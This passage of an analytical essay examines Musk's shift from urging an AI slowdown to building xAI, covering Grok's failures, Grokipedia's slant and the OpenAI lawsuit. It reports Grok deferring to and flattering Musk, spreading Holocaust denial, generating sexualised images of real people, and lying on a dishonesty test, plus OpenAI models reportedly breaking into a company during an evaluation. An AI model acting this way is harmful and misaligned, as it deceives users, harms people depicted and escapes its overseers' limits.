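xAI released Grok 4 the next day. When the AI researcher Jeremy Howard asked for its view of the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's opinions, and 54 of its 64 citations were about him. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had built it, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. The fix was another change to the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version that tells Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values" and avoid searching for an identity defined by others. The same prompt tells it to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demands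 a partisan answer.

As far as anyone knows, nobody at xAI told Grok 4 to defer to Musk. In 2023 Musk warned Rogan that an AI could implicitly pick up values from who built it and where, and Grok's searches are one of the clearest examples of this. They also show that a system can gather evidence carefully and still be poor at finding the truth if it starts with the wrong idea of whose word counts as evidence.

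Grok had been much less deferential to Musk earlier in the year. Chris Morris's *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (2025) reported that Grok answered no and listed many reasons, from spreading misinformation to labour practices at his companies. But Grok was flattering Musk again within three weeks of the October episode. ForkLog's *Grok Ranks Musk Above Celebrities in Looks, Humour, and Athleticism* (2025) describes answers from the new Grok 4.1, which Musk blamed on users manipulating it. Manipulation can't explain Grok's answer to a plain question about whom it likes best. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* reports that when the non-profit CivAI put this question to 20 models, almost all named Mahatma Gandhi, while the latest Grok models always named Musk.

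Grok made worse errors that November, telling French users that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Prosecutors in Paris added the posts to an investigation of X. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, scored six chatbots on how well they recognised and countered antisemitism and extremism. AI CERTs' *ADL Ranks Grok Last in Antisemitism Detection Benchmark* gives Grok 21 points out of 100, compared with 57 for ChatGPT and 80 for Claude. According to Ground News, Grok did well on survey-style questions but scored zero on five of the 15 tests. The tests rewarded chatbots for arguing back as well as for factual accuracy.

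The best evidence in Grok's favour concerns political balance. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate chatbots' answers on 20 divisive issues, without telling them which model had written each answer. On average, answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok's did not. Its answers leaned left on some issues and right on others. Andrew Mark Miller reported for Fox News that xAI markets Grok as the only "non-woke" platform, and the study supports that claim.

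Results from other tests of Grok's politics conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it the only right-leaning one of eight. Stray and colleagues' ratings show whether both sides found an answer acceptable, not whether it was correct, because they deliberately chose questions about values, where people disagree about what ought to happen.

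Musk could fairly say that none of this refutes his argument. He claimed that an AI that sought the truth would be safe, and an AI that praises Hitler or flatters its owner isn't seeking the truth. But by the same reasoning, Grok can't yet count as evidence for his argument. Its record does show that a company can spend heavily on trying to build a truthful AI and still fail repeatedly, often because of a few lines of instructions. With a far more powerful system, xAI might not get the chance to correct those instructions after a failure.

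### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia, which was supposed to correct Wikipedia, opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, all of which Grok had written or adapted. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 56 per cent of the articles it collected carried Wikipedia's licence, and that these were on average 90 per cent similar to the Wikipedia originals. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that later versions depended less on Wikipedia's text.

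Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, including a larger share of academic and government ones. But its more original articles were 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable". Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi site, and 34 of InfoWars, which publishes conspiracy theories. Wikipedia had none of either, though these are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of Grokipedia's size. Musk would object that Wikipedia's editors, whom he considers biased, drew up the list of unreliable sources. That objection is reasonable for some of the newspapers on the list, but not for Stormfront.

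*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) avoids the problem of rating sources by comparing how Wikipedia and Grokipedia write about the same 1,614 American politicians. A language classifier estimated, for each sentence in their biographies, whether the author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In the paper's example, both encyclopedias describe Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signing a law against abortion. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the chance that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 100 per cent for Grokipedia's.

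In February 2026 Grokipedia's biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republican politicians, but for only 53 per cent of Democrats. Koch and Posztos traced the difference to the politicians' own views by comparing each biography with the politician's voting record in Congress. On both sites, biographies read as more conservative the more conservative the politician was, but the slant rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. Its biographies therefore read as more liberal than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and more conservative for the most conservative ones. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

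They also found that Grokipedia did not noticeably favour Musk's allies. It treated Republicans in races where his political fund had spent at least $100,000 about the same as Republicans in similar races without his money.

This is better than crude propaganda, but it doesn't correct Wikipedia. DeWine is a longstanding opponent of abortion, so a truth-seeking AI would find no error in the sentence about him. The slant comes from the choice and placement of true facts. The figures may exaggerate it, because the classifier can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's beliefs. They also measure how far Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, not which is closer to the truth.

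How each encyclopedia handles mistakes may matter more in the long run. Earlier research found that Wikipedia articles became less biased the more often people revised them. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes. Renée DiResta and a colleague reported in Lawfare in August 2026 that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggestions around April without telling anyone. By March, other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, so its errors can spread to chatbots that Musk doesn't own.

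### Safety failures that had nothing to do with false beliefs

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did. Ground News puts the number of sexualised images at 1.8 million. Some appeared to show children, although Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. In mid-January it said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

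Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, as did the European Union under its Digital Services Act, and 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI. In February, French police searched X's offices in Paris.

Grok made these images by following instructions. Better factual accuracy would not have stopped it, because it could have had correct information about who a woman was, and that she had never agreed to the picture, and still produced it. Musk had told Rogan in 2024 that Grok was supposed to do anything legal that a user asked. That policy makes a chatbot's safety depend on its users' intentions and on how accurately it identifies illegal requests.

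xAI does have a written safety policy. It published its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025, three months after its own deadline. The document covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as well as loss of control. To judge the risk of losing control, xAI relied partly on a test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to say things it doesn't believe. The framework allowed xAI to release a model as long as it lied in fewer than half of the cases. By xAI's own figures Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent, and Grok 4.1, released less than three weeks after Musk told Rogan about the recent breakthroughs, lied in 49 per cent when it used its reasoning mode. For a company whose theory of safety is truthfulness, this was a remarkably low standard, and Grok was getting closer to failing it.

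The Future of Life Institute, to which Musk donated $10 million in 2015, gave xAI a D in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The highest grade it gave any company was a C+.

xAI can no longer blame a lack of technical skill. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.6 had scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a leading index of AI ability.

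## Why Musk went from asking for a slowdown to building AI

Late in the October 2025 episode, Rogan asked how to reach a future in which AI made everyone rich. Musk said, as part of his answer, that he had spent "twenty plus years" arguing that AI should slow down, then realised he could "either be a spectator or a participant". He said he could not influence where AI went as a spectator, but by participating he could try to build a truth-seeking AI that loves humanity. Speak places the remark about two hours and forty minutes in, and the website Rude Vulture quotes it in almost the same words.

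The twenty years are an exaggeration, since his public warnings began in 2014. "Spectator" is also a strange word for someone who invested in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI. Since 2014, the only long period when he wasn't involved in a lab building general AI was from February 2018, when he left OpenAI's board, to March 2023, when he registered xAI. His first three conversations with Rogan all took place during that period, so the change looks sharper on the podcast than in his career.

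Rogan also asked Musk what would happen if Grok had to compete with AIs captured by ideologies. Musk thought one truth-seeking AI would be enough, because people would compare it with the others and embarrass their makers into improving them. He said his purchase of Twitter had done the same to other social networks. By this reasoning, xAI could make AI safer by building its own, even if it didn't beat its competitors.

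Earlier in the episode, he gave a reason for wanting AI to arrive soon. He said that interest on the American national debt had overtaken military spending, and that cutting waste could only delay bankruptcy. He argued that only AI and robots could make the economy grow fast enough to pay off the debt. Someone who believes this has a strong motive not to slow AI down, even if he thinks it is dangerous.

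### What he asked for and what he built

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk, one of its best-known signatories, was setting up xAI at around the same time. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, brought up the letter when he cross-examined Musk three years later, according to Robertson (2026).

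A pause on AI above the level of GPT-4 would not have held back xAI, which had no model yet, and could have given it time to catch up. Musk later said he had expected the letter to be futile and had signed it to put his view on record. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but didn't think that was realistic. If he did expect the letter to fail, he wasn't counting on it to help xAI catch up, and his signature is weak evidence that he was willing to hold back himself.

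Musk asked for a referee again that November in London, days before xAI gave Grok to its first testers. Seal reports that he praised Rishi Sunak for inviting China to the British summit and said China was willing to take part in AI safety. That partly answers Martin Ford's 2017 objection, since a slowdown that included China would not give China the lead.

Musk's support for California's SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence that he was sincere. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. xAI had raised $6 billion that May and was finishing a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, so the law would almost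 certainly have applied to its future models.

Musk and xAI have not welcomed every rule since then:

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, a means of shutdown and audits for the largest models | Musk supported it; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| European Union's code of practice for general AI models (2025) | Separate chapters on safety, transparency and copyright | xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation |
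| California's AB 2013 (in force from January 2026) | A public summary of the data used in training | xAI sued to block it |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (passed 2024) | Reasonable care against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | xAI sued to block it in April 2026 |

xAI has accepted rules about catastrophes and fought rules about data and discrimination. That is consistent with Musk's view that extinction matters most. It is also what one would expect from a company that accepts safety rules it can largely meet with documents and resists those that would expose its data or change its product.

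At the federal level, Musk moved away from the agency he had described to Rogan in 2021. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he told *The Economist* in a July 2026 interview that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that people could "be sad about it or join the club". He still wanted some oversight, but mainly from competitors. Under the plan described in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026), the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and each would give its rivals a week or two of early access to a new model. The government would step in only if a company was failing to deal with a flagged security problem. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready for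 release.

The plan has merit because rivals understand these models better than most officials do and have a strong incentive to look for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of it in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's released models and published the results.

But a rival also has a reason to exaggerate a fault, or to overlook one in return for the same favour. Musk himself had told Rogan in 2021 that a government agency was less prone to capture than an industry body. A review just before release also comes too late to address what a model does in its developer's own tests. The OpenAI models that broke into the start-up Hugging Face that month did so during an internal evaluation.

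The companies would also have to trust each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which six of its competitors share information about threats, and that even those six don't show each other unreleased models. Five weeks before the interview, a judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Musk said he and Sam Altman could set aside their differences "for the good of the world".

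In August he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. He said SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else did. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* for these remarks.

Within a month he had also endorsed a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in September so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman and Demis Hassabis made similar appeals, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists Musk among the backers of Amodei's call. These executives rarely support one another in public, according to Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026). Musk used the occasion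 to propose mutual testing again, ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late (The Star, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The law gave him three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

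Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk said he was appealing because there had been no ruling on the merits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence of his motives, but the emails and testimony reveal a good deal about them.

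Emails from 2017 show that by September, two months after his appeal to the governors, Musk was negotiating for control of a new, for-profit OpenAI. The founders had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

Ilya Sutskever and Brockman answered on 20 September that Musk's proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to remaining a non-profit. Early in 2018 he endorsed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board. OpenAI's announcement of his departure accurately cited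 a conflict of interest with Tesla, but it didn't mention these disagreements.

At the trial, Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children when he died (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Altman was defending himself, so his testimony alone is weak evidence. The emails support his claim that Musk wanted control, but not the claim about the children.

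In December 2018, three months after his first appearance on Rogan's show, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the organization had no chance of being relevant compared with Google without a dramatic change. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Whether xAI is the safer builder

Musk explains the change by saying that AI is coming whatever he does, so at least one careful company should build it. Altman had put this idea to him in May 2015, years before xAI, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk thought that was probably worth a conversation, and they launched OpenAI that December.

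Musk told Rogan that nobody would control superintelligence but that its values would matter. Its builders could still influence those values, just as parents influence what kind of adults their children become even though they lose control of them. Landymore overlooks this influence in objecting that if AI is bound to become uncontrollable, it can't matter who builds it first. The possibility of influence supports Musk's decision to build AI only if xAI is good at instilling values, and Grok's repeated failures give little reason to think it is.

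If safety were xAI's main purpose, the company should also be visibly more careful than its competitors. Its choice of Dan Hendrycks as an adviser and Musk's support for SB 1047 fit that purpose, but most of the other evidence does not. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The company's safety policy allowed a great deal of lying, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a D.

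xAI began as a benefit corporation, a business that commits to some public good besides profit. CNBC reported that it had dropped this status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. In court two years later, he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe.

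When lawyers asked why xAI wasn't a charity, Musk said that "for profit companies can be socially beneficial" (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). That is true, but OpenAI makes the same argument in its defence. Asked why he had founded no other non-profit since leaving OpenAI, he answered, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). A theft might explain why he distrusted his old partners, but not why he gave up on the structure he considered necessary for safety.

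TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts that Savitt also confronted Musk with having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", and that Musk didn't recognise the term "safety card". The second point is weaker than it sounds, because "safety card" is an informal name for the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks, and xAI calls its own "model cards".

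Musk may sincerely believe that his intentions make xAI safer, but the company's actions give outsiders little reason to agree.

### Money and rivalry

Commercial interest explains the timing better. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that a chatbot could attract a mass market, and Musk registered xAI less than four months later. xAI built its Memphis data centre, Colossus, in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in about three more months. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, disclosed in its stock-market filing that it had invested more than $12 billion in AI equipment and facilities in 2025, and that the AI business had lost more than $6 billion. Those losses are consistent with a profit motive, because investors were paying for future earnings and SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion.

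The most clearly commercial decision came in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all the computing capacity of the original Colossus, more than 200,000 chips. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic's AI misanthropic and evil. He said he had since met the company's senior staff and been impressed. That may be true, but someone who feared a competitor's AI would not normally supply it with that much computing capacity so soon afterward.

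Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million without receiving any shares, and he began warning about AI nine years before he had a chatbot to sell. He also supported a bill that would have imposed costs on xAI. OpenAI says that in the 2017 talks he wanted a majority stake partly because he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If that is right, he wanted money mainly for his other projects, and it makes little sense to ask whether he wanted money or wanted to shape the future.

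Rivalry explains several of Musk's actions that money doesn't. Musk told jurors that he had helped set up OpenAI as a non-profit because he worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to have sole control of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. After OpenAI overtook Google, it became his main target. He led a $97.4 billion bid for it in February 2025. He sued it over its mission, xAI sued it over trade secrets, and his companies sued both OpenAI and Apple, which later settled (AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026)). Altman testified that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI and had tried to poach its staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

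Savitt said Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The record mostly supports this. Musk sued over OpenAI's profit-seeking only after he had tried and failed to take charge of a profit-seeking OpenAI himself. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also reports that he admitted xAI had to some extent trained its AI on the output of models from OpenAI, the company he had called dangerous. He said it was standard practice to use other AIs to check one's own.

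A grudge against OpenAI doesn't explain why Musk was already worried about AI in 2014, before OpenAI existed. It also doesn't explain the deal with Anthropic, which competes with xAI as directly as OpenAI does.

### His political turn

Musk said in May 2022 that he would vote Republican, and he bought Twitter that October. In December he wrote that training AI to be woke, which he equated with lying, was deadly. He founded xAI within three months. His description of the danger changed with his political opinions, as it should have if politics drove his decision to build AI. From 2023 onwards he described biased chatbots to Rogan, which he had hardly mentioned in his earlier warnings. xAI's suit against Colorado also fits this explanation, since the company argued that the law would force the state's views on Grok.

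Politics explains much less about why he started building. He had co-founded one laboratory and tried to take control of it years before he talked about a "woke mind virus". His positions on regulation also do not follow the Republican line. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, but he supported SB 1047 six weeks later.

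His spending that year is harder to reconcile with his warnings. He put more than $250 million into electing Trump and other Republicans. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. If Musk believed that AI had a one in five chance of killing everyone, it is surprising that he gave so much to a candidate who had promised to remove one of the few federal checks on it. He did have other reasons to support Trump, such as immigration and federal spending.

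### Whether he changed at all

Musk's position may have changed less than it seems. He was already fatalistic in 2018, when he told Rogan that the answer to AI was "If you can't beat it, join it." In 2026 he told *The Economist* that people could join the club. He meant something different by joining in 2018, when he was talking about brain implants, but the reasoning is the same. Altman's email suggests that this reasoning was also behind OpenAI in 2015.

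His conduct supports this view. In 2017, 2023 and 2026 he asked for AI to slow down while trying to build it, so he never simply switched from one position to the other. But he became more successful over those years. He failed to get control of a laboratory in 2017, then founded one in 2023 that nobody could take from him.

This can't explain everything either. Musk once wanted a government agency with the power to stop companies, and now he wants rival companies to act first and the government last. His position changed after he became the owner of a company that such an agency would regulate.

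The best explanation combines several of these. Musk has believed since at least 2015 that AI is coming regardless, and he has repeatedly wanted to be the person in charge of it. Together, these explain most of his conduct, including in the years before he had a product to promote. ChatGPT's success helps explain why he acted in 2023, and his politics explain his criticisms of his competitors' AI.

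### The charge of hypocrisy

At the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that "despite these risks" from AI, he was creating a company "in the exact same space", according to Ortutay. The judge added that people didn't want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands, and told both sides to keep AI's dangers to humanity out of the case.

Musk's best reply is that someone can want a rule for everyone without following it alone. A country can propose nuclear disarmament, for example, without giving up its own weapons first. If he was right in 2017 that a company holding back alone would only lose to the others, stopping xAI would leave the danger almost unchanged. On this view, his support for SB 1047 matters more than his data centres, because he was asking for a rule that would bind his own company.

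The reply answers the criticism that he gave up on a slowdown, but not the criticism that he is motivated by profit. No competitor forced him to drop xAI's public-benefit status, keep a tiny safety team or release Grok with so few safeguards. By the same reasoning, if the other leading companies agree to slow down, as several of their heads said in September 2026 they wanted to, he will have no excuse for carrying on.

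### The cost of another competitor

A more serious problem for Musk is that every new company may make the race faster and more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams, as Musk has done, can raise the danger, especially when skipping precautions matters more than skill. Hostility between teams, which Musk has also increased, can raise it too, because a team that hates its rivals will risk more to beat them.

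The model also implies that Musk's peer-review plan could add to the danger. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. Early access to competitors' AI models would give teams that information. But the model leaves out the faults that reviewers might find, so it doesn't show that the plan would do harm overall.

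Musk's argument depends on how much xAI's entry makes its competitors hurry, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the existing companies' AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, that xAI's would have a 10 per cent chance, and that xAI has a one in five chance of developing advanced AI first. Its entry cuts the total risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20). But if the extra competition makes the others hurry, and their risk rises to 23 per cent, the total becomes 20.4 per cent. In this example, xAI would do more harm than good if it raised its competitors' risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, even though its own AI would be twice as safe as theirs. In reality, xAI does not appear to be any safer than its competitors.

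Musk's other theory is that Grok will shame other companies into improving their AI. If that were true, it would reverse the effect. The best example of a company changing its AI under public pressure is Google's overhaul of Gemini in 2024, but that pressure came from users, journalists and Musk's own posts. Musk needed an audience to add to it, but could have done so without a chatbot.

Musk could also argue that xAI made little difference because Microsoft and Google were already rushing out chatbots in 2023. That may be true, but it is much harder to say the same of OpenAI. Musk testified that OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist" and alarmed him about Google. He helped found it as a safer developer, and its release of ChatGPT set off the race he complains about. Some of its staff had already left to found Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising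 AI too fast. Musk founded xAI two years after Anthropic was founded. Each new company added a competitor to the race, though its founders thought they would be more responsible than those before them.
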